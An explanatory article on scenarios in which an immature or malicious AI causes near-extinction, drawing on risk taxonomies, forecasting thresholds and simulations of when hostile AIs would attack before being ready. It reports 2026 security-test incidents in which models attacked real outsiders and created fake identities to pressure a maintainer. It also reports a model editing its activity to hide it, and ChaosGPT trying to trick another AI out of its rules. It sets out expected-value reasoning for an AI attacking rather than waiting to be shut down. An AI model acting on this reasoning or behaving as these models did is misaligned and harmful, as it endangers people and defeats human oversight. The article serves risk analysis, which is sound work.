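# Near-extinction caused by an immature or malicious AI: the scenarios and how likely they are

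## What near-extinction by an immature or malicious AI means

Near-extinction is the death of nearly all humans, with some left alive. An artificial intelligence could in principle cause it by starting a nuclear war, helping to make new diseases, or breaking the systems that supply food and power, and might do so while still far too weak to take over the world. Writers on the dangers of AI have seldom treated this outcome by itself. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger observed that public debate focused mostly on either mild harms such as unemployment or extinction caused by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) fixed on some random goal. Most published estimates still concern either extinction or a takeover by AI, so readers interested in near-extinction have to check which outcome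 each number refers to.

### The thresholds

Near-extinction means the death of at least 95% of people, with some survivors. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so near-extinction today would mean at least about 7.8 billion deaths and at most 410 million survivors. That maximum is somewhat more than the current population of the United States, though the survivors would presumably be spread very unevenly around the world.

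| Outcome | Threshold | With 8.2 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | at least 10% dead within five years | at least 820 million dead |
| Near-extinction | at least 95% dead, some survivors | at most 410 million left |
| Extinction, as some forecasters count it | fewer than 5,000 people left | more than 99.9999% dead |
| Extinction in the strict sense | nobody left | 8.2 billion dead |

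Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), a set of questions about global disasters on a public forecasting website, uses the 95% line. To meet it, at least 10% of people must die within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. The longer period matters because hunger and disease can keep killing people for years after a war ends. The rules set no minimum number of survivors, so a forecast of "95% or more" includes full extinction. A separate Metaculus question, *Will extinction occur within 20 years*, starts from a drop in world population to under 400 million and treats extinction as a possible later event, which comes closer to separating near-extinction from extinction.

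The figure of 5,000 comes from a 2022 tournament, described by Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 people estimated extreme risks. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. On Metaculus, lbiii (2024) used the same threshold for a question on extinction caused by AI. Under this threshold, humanity would count as extinct with 4,000 people still alive, although by the strict definition this is near-extinction.

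All of these thresholds are conventions. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found writers who set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths, a tenth of humanity or a quarter of it. They call the first two figures arbitrary, but those who proposed a quarter chose it to set apart disasters without historical precedent.

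Few events have killed even 10% of humanity. By the figures in Sundaram and Mani's review, Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, and the influenza of 1918 killed 5.4% of humanity on the highest estimate. They count the Black Death as passing 10%, with more than half of the world's population dead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives about 20% for both the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, but each took decades and so would fail the five-year test. The lower figure for the Black Death looks more likely, since historians usually give losses of around half for Europe rather than for the world. Nothing in recorded history comes near 95%, so nobody can estimate the chance of near-extinction by counting how often it has happened.

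### Neighbouring outcomes

Extinction in the strict sense leaves no living human. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that a catastrophe that killed billions would still fall short of extinction if anyone lived through it. People live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction that shows how AI could wreck the world's institutions must also explain how the last survivors would die. An argument for near-extinction doesn't have to explain that, but it must still account for the deaths of nineteen in every twenty people, far more than a very bad war would kill.

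Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of organisation, industry and institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for it, and they stress that a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. It is hard to picture 95% of people dying without a collapse, but a society can lose its governments and its power grid while most of its members live. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* gives the definition of an unrecoverable collapse that one Forecasting Research Institute project used, which is a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A near-extinction with 400 million survivors would begin with 400 times that population.

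An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 definition Sundaram and Mani quote, wrote of outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the wider term is useful: extinction alone does not cover all the cases of interest. Near-extinction belongs in this category only if the survivors never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki express the dependence as a product:

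P(catastrophe and existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe, and Q is the conditional probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has struck, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence over its own future. If p were 2% and Q were 90% (numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic), the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route would be 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. A person can therefore consistently think near-extinction fairly likely and an existential catastrophe by that route unlikely. People who disagree about the existential risk may agree on p and differ only on Q.

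In an AI takeover, AIs seize effectively all power from humans, with or without mass death. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, make a similar distinction between power and death. In their scenarios, a superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world, and then uses it to cause a catastrophe. They do not count the lead itself as a catastrophe, though they admit that this is contestable. An immature AI never gains such a lead, but its attack could still kill most of humanity and leave nobody, including the AI, in control.

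### Immature AI and young AI

An "immature AI" can do great harm but is too weak, or too flawed in judgment, to defeat humanity and run the world without people. The term is not standard. The closest published idea is the "young AI" of Turchin and Denkenberger, who classify AI disasters along two axes.

Their first axis is the AI's power, which has three levels. Narrow AI may outdo humans in one domain, such as finding weaknesses in software, but it does not improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger put the systems of 2018 at this level, along with the autonomous drones and home robots they expected soon. Young AI is slightly more capable than humans and improves itself, but it must still fight for its survival. It may be confined by the developers it has turned against, or hiding on the internet after an escape. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and may spread beyond it.

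A young AI in hiding would be weak, which would limit its choice of weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger think it could provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple bioweapon, or spread a computer virus through robots and other machines. An AI able to build more sophisticated tools, such as its own nanomachines, could probably take over without killing anyone. Time pressure from rival AIs and from owners who might switch it off would also favour crude methods. They therefore expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power, and to decline afterwards. Their argument concerns systems that did not exist when they wrote, and no data support it, but it gives a definite reason why a weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one.

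"Young" and "immature" match only loosely. A young AI is improving itself and becoming more capable, but an immature AI may be doing neither. It could be a narrow system connected to weapons, or a general one that never gets any better. Language models that write code and carry out long tasks, which came after 2018, also fit the three levels awkwardly. They are too general for the narrow level, and the young level requires an AI that is already fighting for its survival. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe, so in several of their scenarios the AI kills everyone. Anyone who uses such a scenario for near-extinction has to explain why the AI would not kill everyone.

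Turchin and Denkenberger's second axis is whose agency causes the disaster. Humans may cause it through error, terrorism, or taking risks for profit, as when an AI company's owners neglect safety to earn more. The AI may cause it through its own bugs. The disaster may also come from how the two interact, because the AI's aims do not match human values, it misreads those values, or it does exactly what malevolent people want. They add disasters caused by many agents, such as an arms race, and disasters that involve no agent, such as harmful advice from a system that only answers questions.

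The two axes, the AI's level of power and the location of agency, form a grid, with examples in many of its cells. A person might mistakenly give the wrong command to a robotic army run by narrow AI. A young AI might kill humans to achieve world domination if it has its own aims, or build a doomsday weapon for blackmail if it obeys malevolent humans. The AI's level of power indicates roughly how much time remains to prepare, and the location of agency indicates whether prevention should focus on scientists, states, society as a whole, or the AI.

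### Three cases

For near-extinction, most of that second axis reduces to three cases.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI can behave catastrophically without malevolent intent if its objective was badly specified or it generalized unexpectedly from its training. For example, a state might rely on an AI to plan its nuclear strategy, and the AI might select a pre-emptive strike because it calculates that this is the way to "win". Turchin and Denkenberger list this among the possible failures of automated deterrence.

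An immature AI may have a harmful aim. For example, an AI that has escaped from its developers might release a pathogen to stop other laboratories from building rivals. It would not need to hate people either, since killing them could be purely a means. Such an AI is malicious because it aims to harm people, whether it was built to, was ordered to, or acquired that aim in training. "Misaligned" is a broader word for any AI whose aims differ from what its developers intended, including one that wishes nobody harm.

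A malicious person may use an immature AI. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a biohacker who uses a narrow AI to calculate the most dangerous genomes, then makes many viruses and starts several pandemics at once. The AI does what the biohacker asks and has no aim of its own to kill people.

Some cases fit more than one category. A hacker might build an AI whose goal is to kill everyone. Once it could carry on without its maker, the case would look more like an AI with a harmful aim than a person with a tool, though the hacker would still be to blame. An older scheme, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, sorts the disasters that a small group can trigger by what the group knew and wanted. The risk is "unseen" if its members did not suspect the harm, an "accident" if they foresaw the harm but did not intend it, and "malicious" if they intended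 it. A flawed AI falls under the first or second heading, and the biohacker under the third. An AI with a harmful aim does not fit well under any of them, because its makers may have suspected nothing while the AI itself pursues the harm.

### Four conditions

Every scenario of near-extinction, in any of these cases, must meet four conditions:

1. Something starts the attack (or the accident that does the work of one).
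2. The means can kill billions of people.
3. Defences fail for long enough.
4. The killing stops before everyone is dead.

The list adapts the argument of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from reaching everybody. In those terms, near-extinction happens when prevention and response fail and resilience barely holds. Avin, Wintle and colleagues use a similar breakdown in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*: which critical systems a disaster hits, how it spreads around the globe, and why prevention or mitigation fails.

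The starting condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because people tend to notice and discourage processes that hurt them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a dangerous process must therefore either need very little human help or get around this tendency.

"Billions" in the second condition also has to be read strictly. A weapon that killed 3 billion people would cause the worst disaster in history but leave 5.2 billion alive, more than twelve times the limit for near-extinction. The damage may be huge from the start, grow enormously in a few steps, or spread through many moderate steps, as an infection does. It can also be indirect. Sundaram and Mani retell an example from Avin and colleagues in which an asteroid causes the most harm by raising a dust cloud that disrupts the world's food supply.

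How long defences must fail depends on the means of attack. An attack succeeds if it hampers the response or has so much momentum that people can no longer do anything about it. In a nuclear missile attack, people make the decisive choices within minutes. A pandemic gives them much longer to react, so the attack has to outlast their response.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people live all over the planet, that some have no outside contact for months at a time, and that some have several years' worth of stored food. These facts help explain in general why an attack might not kill everyone, but they don't show that a particular attack would leave survivors. A complete scenario therefore needs to include a reason why its attack would.

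The four conditions work like the "AND" gate in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace which combinations of failures lead to an accident. Barrett and Baum drew such a tree for superintelligence, with six conditions that must all hold, among them that people succeed in building an AI capable of improving itself into a superintelligence and that containment then fails. Remove any one and their catastrophe does not occur. For near-extinction the probability of a single scenario is likewise a product:

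P = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If each factor were one half, again for illustration, the scenario would have a one in sixteen chance. The total risk would combine the probabilities of all the scenarios, counting any overlap only once.

The factors are not independent, and this is the biggest difference between estimating near-extinction and estimating extinction. A more capable AI would find it easier to obtain deadly means and defeat the defences, which raises the second and third factors. It would also be better at finding the survivors, which lowers the fourth. Near-extinction means the deaths of at least 95% of people but not everyone, so an attacker has to be strong enough to kill that many but too weak, or too indifferent, to kill the rest.

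## Why an AI might attack before it could win

An AI that wanted power and could plan ahead would have good reason to behave well until it was able to win. An early attack would reveal that it was dangerous, and people could then shut it down. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI does better by collaborating with its owners than by escaping from them, because it then needs no resources for hiding or fighting. It could keep collaborating until it was a full-grown superintelligence. An AI might still launch an attack that killed most people without putting it in charge if waiting had become more dangerous than attacking, if it misjudged its chances, or if it accepted terrible odds because it stood to gain so much. These reasons to wait don't apply to an AI that kills by accident or in the course of some narrow task, because it isn't trying to win.

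### The cost of waiting

Suppose an AI gains nothing if people or rivals stop it. It should then attack now, instead of preparing further, if

p(now) > s × p(later)

Here p(now) is the AI's chance of winning today, p(later) is its chance once it is ready, and s is the chance that nobody shuts it down, replaces it or beats it to power in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten years of preparation would give an AI an 80% chance of winning, but that it runs a 20% risk each year of being stopped. It would have about an 11% chance of lasting the ten years, so waiting would give it only a 9% chance of winning. If it had a 10% chance today, it would do better to attack now, even though it would probably fail. If the yearly risk were 5%, waiting would give it a 48% chance, and it would do better to wait. An AI that valued its ordinary work would need better odds before attacking,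 because it would have more to lose.

Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI to face a high risk of this kind. They think people would hunt an escaped AI by every available means, including shutting down the internet, turning off electricity worldwide and even launching nuclear strikes. Its former owners would probably still have its source code, so they could run a copy to find the original. Turchin and Denkenberger call this copy the most immediate danger to the escaped AI.

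Competition from other projects could also push an AI to attack early. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about a hundred teams are trying to build a general AI and that all of them will succeed, at evenly spaced times, within two years of one another. A new AI would then appear about every seven days. An AI that improves itself has to test each new version, so a week might not be long enough to gain a decisive advantage. The first AI would therefore have a reason to stop rival projects in many places at once, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a global catastrophe may be the most effective way to do that.

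The seven-day gap comes from dividing two years by a hundred teams, and both figures are guesses. With eight serious teams, the gap would be three months. The argument is also incomplete, because an AI with a short lead could try to sabotage its rivals or bargain with them without killing anyone. It supports only the more modest claim that close competition shortens the time an AI can safely wait.

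Time pressure would affect AIs with very different aims. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a harmful AI and a truly benevolent one would behave almost the same way at this stage, because neither would yet have the time or resources to pursue its final goals. The benevolent one might choose a gentler route to power, but only if that did not endanger its success.

A large enough prize can also lead an AI to attack when it will probably lose. An AI that maximises expected value multiplies the value of the prize by the chance of winning it, so control of a galaxy might justify an attack with a one in a million chance of success. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a young AI that builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to use it unless humanity submits. If the AI values victory highly enough, it could judge the plan worthwhile even if it had to carry out the threat 99% of the time. This reasoning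 works only if the AI puts no upper limit on the value of winning. An AI that valued a galaxy only slightly more than a secure data centre would not take the risk.

### A thousand overconfident AIs

Overconfidence could set off a premature attack even if most AIs judged their chances well. A simulation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates this. A thousand hostile AIs begin plotting at the same time. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, such as 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is ten years. The AIs' estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years. Over many runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and it never came close to year ten.

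This is because the timing of the first attack depends only on the lowest of the thousand estimates. An estimate below four years is three standard deviations under the mean, and any one AI has a 0.135% chance of making it. Among a thousand AIs, an average of 1.35 will make an estimate that low, and there is a 74% chance that at least one will.

Statisticians call the lowest of a set of random values its first order statistic. If n AIs make independent estimates, then

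P(no attack before year t) = [1 − Φ((t − 10) / 2)]ⁿ

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one AI is still waiting at year t, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n are still waiting. For a thousand AIs, the first attack comes at 3.5 years on average, and nine times out of ten between 2.2 and 4.5 years.

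| Hostile AIs | Average date of first attack | Chance that the first attack comes at year ten or later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

The forum writer also ran the simulation with fewer AIs. With ten, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years, and the attacker was almost never ready. With three, the writer saw a decent chance of a first attack on time and about the same chance of one at least four years early. The formula gives a lower chance, 7%, of an attack that early.

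The spread of the estimates matters more than the number of AIs. Going from ten AIs to a thousand brings the average first attack forward by 3.4 years. With a thousand AIs, halving the standard deviation from two years to one pushes it back by almost as much, to 6.8 years. Nobody knows the true spread, but the writer thinks two years is fair to the AIs because people's answers to similar questions vary far more.

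The assumption that the AIs err independently is weaker. Many of the AIs running at any one time are copies of a few models, and copies would tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in the estimates came from an error that all thousand AIs shared, the average first attack would come at 5.4 years instead of 3.5. That is still far too early for the attacker to win, but having many AIs brings the first attack forward by less than one would expect from their number.

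In a second simulation by the writer, developers released AIs one after another over five years. The preparation an AI needed fell from ten years for the first models to one year for the last, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates fell from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, before the better models were released, from an AI that had underestimated the preparation it needed by 7.6 years.

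### Would the first attack really come early?

The simulations leave out several things that could delay the first attack until an AI was able to win. One is very fast self-improvement. An AI that went from harmless to unbeatable within days might win before any weaker AI had attacked. The forum writer considers such a jump extremely unlikely, and adds that weaker AIs might attack before any AI was capable enough to begin it.

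AIs might also cooperate, either to restrain the hasty ones or to attack together. The writer doubts this, because AIs with very different training would find it hard to trust one another, especially if some were irrational. People would also have more chances to discover a large conspiracy, and its members more chances to betray it. These objections are weaker for copies of a single model, which could presumably predict one another's behaviour. If most hostile AIs were copies, they would make fewer independent mistakes and cooperate more easily, both of which would make a premature attack less likely.

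A cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain of victory, but in the first simulation every AI would have to add about six and a half years to its own estimate just to delay the average first attack to year ten. A single AI that skipped this margin could still attack too early and ruin the plan for the others. Waiting also exposes an AI to shutdown or replacement by a better successor, which an AI that knows it is mediocre has the most reason to fear.

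The simulations have one setting in which the first attacker is competent. The writer spread the releases over 50 years and let the necessary preparation fall from 100 years to one and the standard deviation from ten years to 0.1. Takeover was so hard at first that even the most overconfident early AIs were still plotting when much better ones arrived, attacked on time and won. When the writer cut the initial preparation from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. The argument for early attacks therefore depends on takeover looking feasible, at least to a foolish AI, fairly soon after hostile AIs appear.

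Training might also remove hostile aims so reliably that no AI ever plots. People could still misuse AI, and the writer applies the same reasoning to them, since the group that most overestimates its AI would tend to strike first. The effect would be weaker because few people want to rule the world, and an extreme mistake is less likely among a small number of plotters.

### Ready to kill but not to win

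Near-extinction requires an attacker prepared well enough to kill billions of people but not well enough to win. The first simulation gives an idea of how narrow that window could be. If winning still takes ten years of preparation and killing billions takes three, about 79% of first attacks would come late enough to kill billions. That share falls to 26% if killing billions takes four years of preparation, and to 0.2% if it takes five.

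Most premature attacks would probably be too weak to cause near-extinction. An AI that attacks too early out of overconfidence will also prepare too little, and if it is bad at judging its chances, it may well be bad at planning the attack too. In the forum writer's story illustrating the argument, the failed attacks kill dozens of people, then several thousand, but never close to a billion.

An AI could get around this limit in two ways. First, people may already have done the preparation for it. Even a very simple program with little time to prepare could kill billions if somebody connected it to nuclear launch systems.

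The second is that later attacks may follow the first. In the simulation, only about six of the thousand AIs would attack before year five, but almost half would attack between years five and ten. If an AI needed five years of preparation to be able to kill billions, hundreds would attack after reaching that point unless something stopped them. A failed attack would probably provoke a political reaction that made the next one harder. The writer suggests it might also lead some of the remaining AIs to attack at once, ready or not, for fear of a crackdown.

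### Reckless conduct in 2026

No AI has tried to take over the world, so nobody can check these arguments against a real case. The closest evidence comes from security tests in 2026, in which AI models attacked people and companies that were not part of the tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

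Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took the statements in the models' reasoning at face value, and in July it described the incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

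Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. But it continued in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came to light on 28 July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a security challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' safeguards against misuse switched off. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment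 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

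For AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

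In every incident the model was trying to complete a task people had given it, which was itself a cyberattack, so none of this is evidence of a wish to kill. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI concluded that Mythos 5 had acted to solve the challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the motive was probably task completion, though they call motives difficult to analyse. The attacks damaged data and accounts but physically hurt nobody. Mythos 5 was misaligned in these tests, but it attacked outsiders because they seemed to offer a way to the hidden data.

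Anthropic found no concealment and no coordination between AIs in its four cases, but at AISI, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public. One agent also left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. This shows that models can hide what they are doing and use one another's work without being told to, though it is a long way from a coalition of hostile AIs.

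Similar behaviour has occurred outside tests. Anthropic describes a case in which the human maintainer of a software library rejected an autonomous AI agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind.

These cases support the premise that a capable AI can press on recklessly and talk itself into believing that it is allowed to. The forum writer's AIs make honest mistakes, and as many guess too high as too low. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments Mythos 5 gave about the maintainer always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. If AIs judged their own readiness in the same way, their estimates would be too low on average. A shared bias of two years would bring the average first attack in the thousand-AI simulation forward from 3.5 years to 1.5. Nobody has tested whether the bias extends to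 such judgements, and a security exercise that lasts a day or so is very different from years of plotting.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. The reason is unclear, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved well because of that. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

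## How an AI comes to be malicious

A malicious AI aims to cause harm. Somebody may have given it that aim on purpose, or it may have acquired the aim in training while its developers were trying to teach it something else. The models in the 2026 security incidents, by contrast, harmed outsiders because that seemed to help with an assigned task.

### Who intends the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies disasters in which AI helps to kill "all or almost all" humans, which includes near-extinction. The first question in its decision tree is whether anyone intended the killing. Intentional disasters are then sorted by whether the intent came from a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. A disaster that fits several categories goes into the earliest one in the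 tree.

"Intent" has a broad meaning here. If somebody means to kill only part of the population and nearly everyone dies as a result, the disaster counts as intentional, much as the law can treat a murderer's unplanned victims as murdered. A border war that escalated this far would therefore count, even if nobody on either side wanted to end humanity.

| Who intends the killing | Critch and Tsimerman's scenario | What the AI must be able to do |
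|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy, solar panels replace farmland and people starve | Run the economy without people |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each crossed border with a deeper attack | Command millions of drones under rules set by people |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases pathogens, with a vaccine for its own staff | Build and run a secret weapons laboratory with robots |
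| Individuals | Groups that want everyone dead rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds | Simulate the real world accurately and help with the attack |
| The AI itself | Two AIs seize power, win a war with human allies and later kill the rest | Take over the world |

These are stories, with no probabilities attached. An immature AI could not do what the AI does in the first or last story, because both require machines that can run the world without people. In the other three, the intent to kill comes from people. The scheme also allows for a case that Critch and Tsimerman don't describe, in which an AI wants to kill people but is too weak to take power.

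### People who want mass death

Few violent groups want to kill most of humanity, because most need people to rule, liberate or convert. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wrecking global society. North Korea's leaders might see some use in a nuclear attack, but an all-out exchange could ruin harvests worldwide and weaken their hold on territory.

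*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) identifies three ideologies that could lead a group to try to wipe out humanity. Some believers think this corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can come. Extreme environmentalists may want to rid the planet of humans for the sake of other species. Strong negative utilitarians, who think morality consists in reducing suffering, could conclude that ending all human life would be a kindness, though no violent group has yet explicitly adopted this view.

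Some of these people would prefer near-extinction to extinction. The radical environmental group RISE, for example, planned to spare only a small band of revolutionaries, whose descendants would repopulate the planet. Many believers in a cleansing apocalypse also expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates four possible goals: killing a large part of the population (the closest to near-extinction), destroying civilization, triggering a global war, and causing extinction.

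An attacker's goal also affects the choice of weapon. Torres expects a negative utilitarian to look for something that would kill everyone, because any survivors might only suffer more. Somebody like Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who wanted civilization to collapse but not humanity to go extinct, would be more likely to choose a pathogen or nuclear weapons. An attacker might therefore leave survivors on purpose, although it is doubtful that anyone could control a pandemic so precisely.

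Nobody has counted the people who would kill most of humanity if they could. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly would, because human beliefs and troubles are so varied. Surveys measure broader traits and beliefs, which are a poor guide to the number. According to *What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least about 2% of people are psychopaths. In a study of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. But 2% of humanity is 164 million people, and practically none of them has attempted mass murder. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime, but presumably few of them plan to end it themselves.

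### What AI changes for them

The few people who have tried to cause a catastrophe on this scale have so far lacked the means. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to set off an apocalyptic war, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for making earthquakes. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

Individuals with the same wish face a further obstacle, because they have no accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that an attack on this scale would be much harder for an individual than for a group, and that a group generally needs a shared ideology. Far fewer ideologies than private grievances could make someone want global destruction. An AI that could do the accomplices' work would remove this obstacle, because it wouldn't have to share the attacker's beliefs.

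If n people want to kill most of humanity, and each has a probability q of succeeding within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that one person in 100 million wants to destroy humanity, which makes 82 people, and that each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding in a given decade. The total risk is then 0.8% per decade. If AI raised each person's chance to 1%, the total would be 56%, even if no one else wanted to do it. These numbers are invented, and the formula treats the attackers as independent. It also leaves out that governments might respond to a failed attempt or use AI to find plots. Kallenborn and Ackerman call the overall likelihood of terrorists destroying humanity or civilization "extremely low" in the near to medium term, though they expect that advances in AI may lower the barriers considerably.

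A murderous wish leads to a sustained attempt only if the person keeps at it through months of failure, the police don't find out, and an AI capable of helping is willing to help. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but this protection is weak for models that anyone can download and modify. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, points out that people who can keep training a released model can undo much of its alignment.

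### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model pursue goals over many steps, told an AI to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The user named the AI ChaosGPT and set it to run until it succeeded (Vice, *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, 2023).

ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then asked a second AI to research weapons. The second AI replied that it was focused only on peace, so ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching the web. When Vice wrote about it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

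In 2023, one user gave ChaosGPT a murderous aim with a few lines of text, but it lacked the ability to carry it out. AI agents have since broken into the systems of real companies, so ChaosGPT's incompetence is no longer very reassuring. But such an order works only while the underlying model complies and somebody keeps the program running, perhaps for months, without a provider noticing.

### Threats that go wrong

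Governments and companies may risk mass death without wanting it, because they hope to gain by making a threat. In Critch and Tsimerman's company scenario, the robotics firm intends to use its vaccine to protect its staff and as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months. The vaccinated employees would presumably be among the survivors, so this scenario fits near-extinction better than most others do.

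In the scenario about states, leaders program "red lines" into their drones to look tough during negotiations. The policy is difficult to reverse later, and reversing it makes the leaders look weak. As the fighting spreads, the drones can keep fighting even as the people they are defending die out.

A threat is useful to the person making it only if the other side gives in. It ends in mass killing only if the threatener has a weapon that can kill billions, the other side refuses or misunderstands, and the threatener then carries out the threat or can't stop a machine from doing so. AI most directly affects the last condition, because a human commander might hesitate, but an automatic system would follow its rule unless somebody had built in a way to call it off.

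### Hostility learned in training

An AI can also become hostile without anyone ordering it to. Fine-tuning adapts a finished language model to a task by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, found that fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow task could unexpectedly make it hostile in general. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

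According to Quanta Magazine, the team fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. One of the models was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure or suggested harming people. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o ordinary questions, such as what it wished for. It gave clearly misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4o almost never did. Its worst answers included statements that AIs should enslave humans and that it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it.

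GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, showed the effect less often. GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, took this as a sign that larger models might be more vulnerable.

The hostile model was not especially obedient to people with bad intentions, and it refused to provide a recipe for napalm. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the hostile model did. Hostility and willingness to help people do harm therefore seem to be separate defects.

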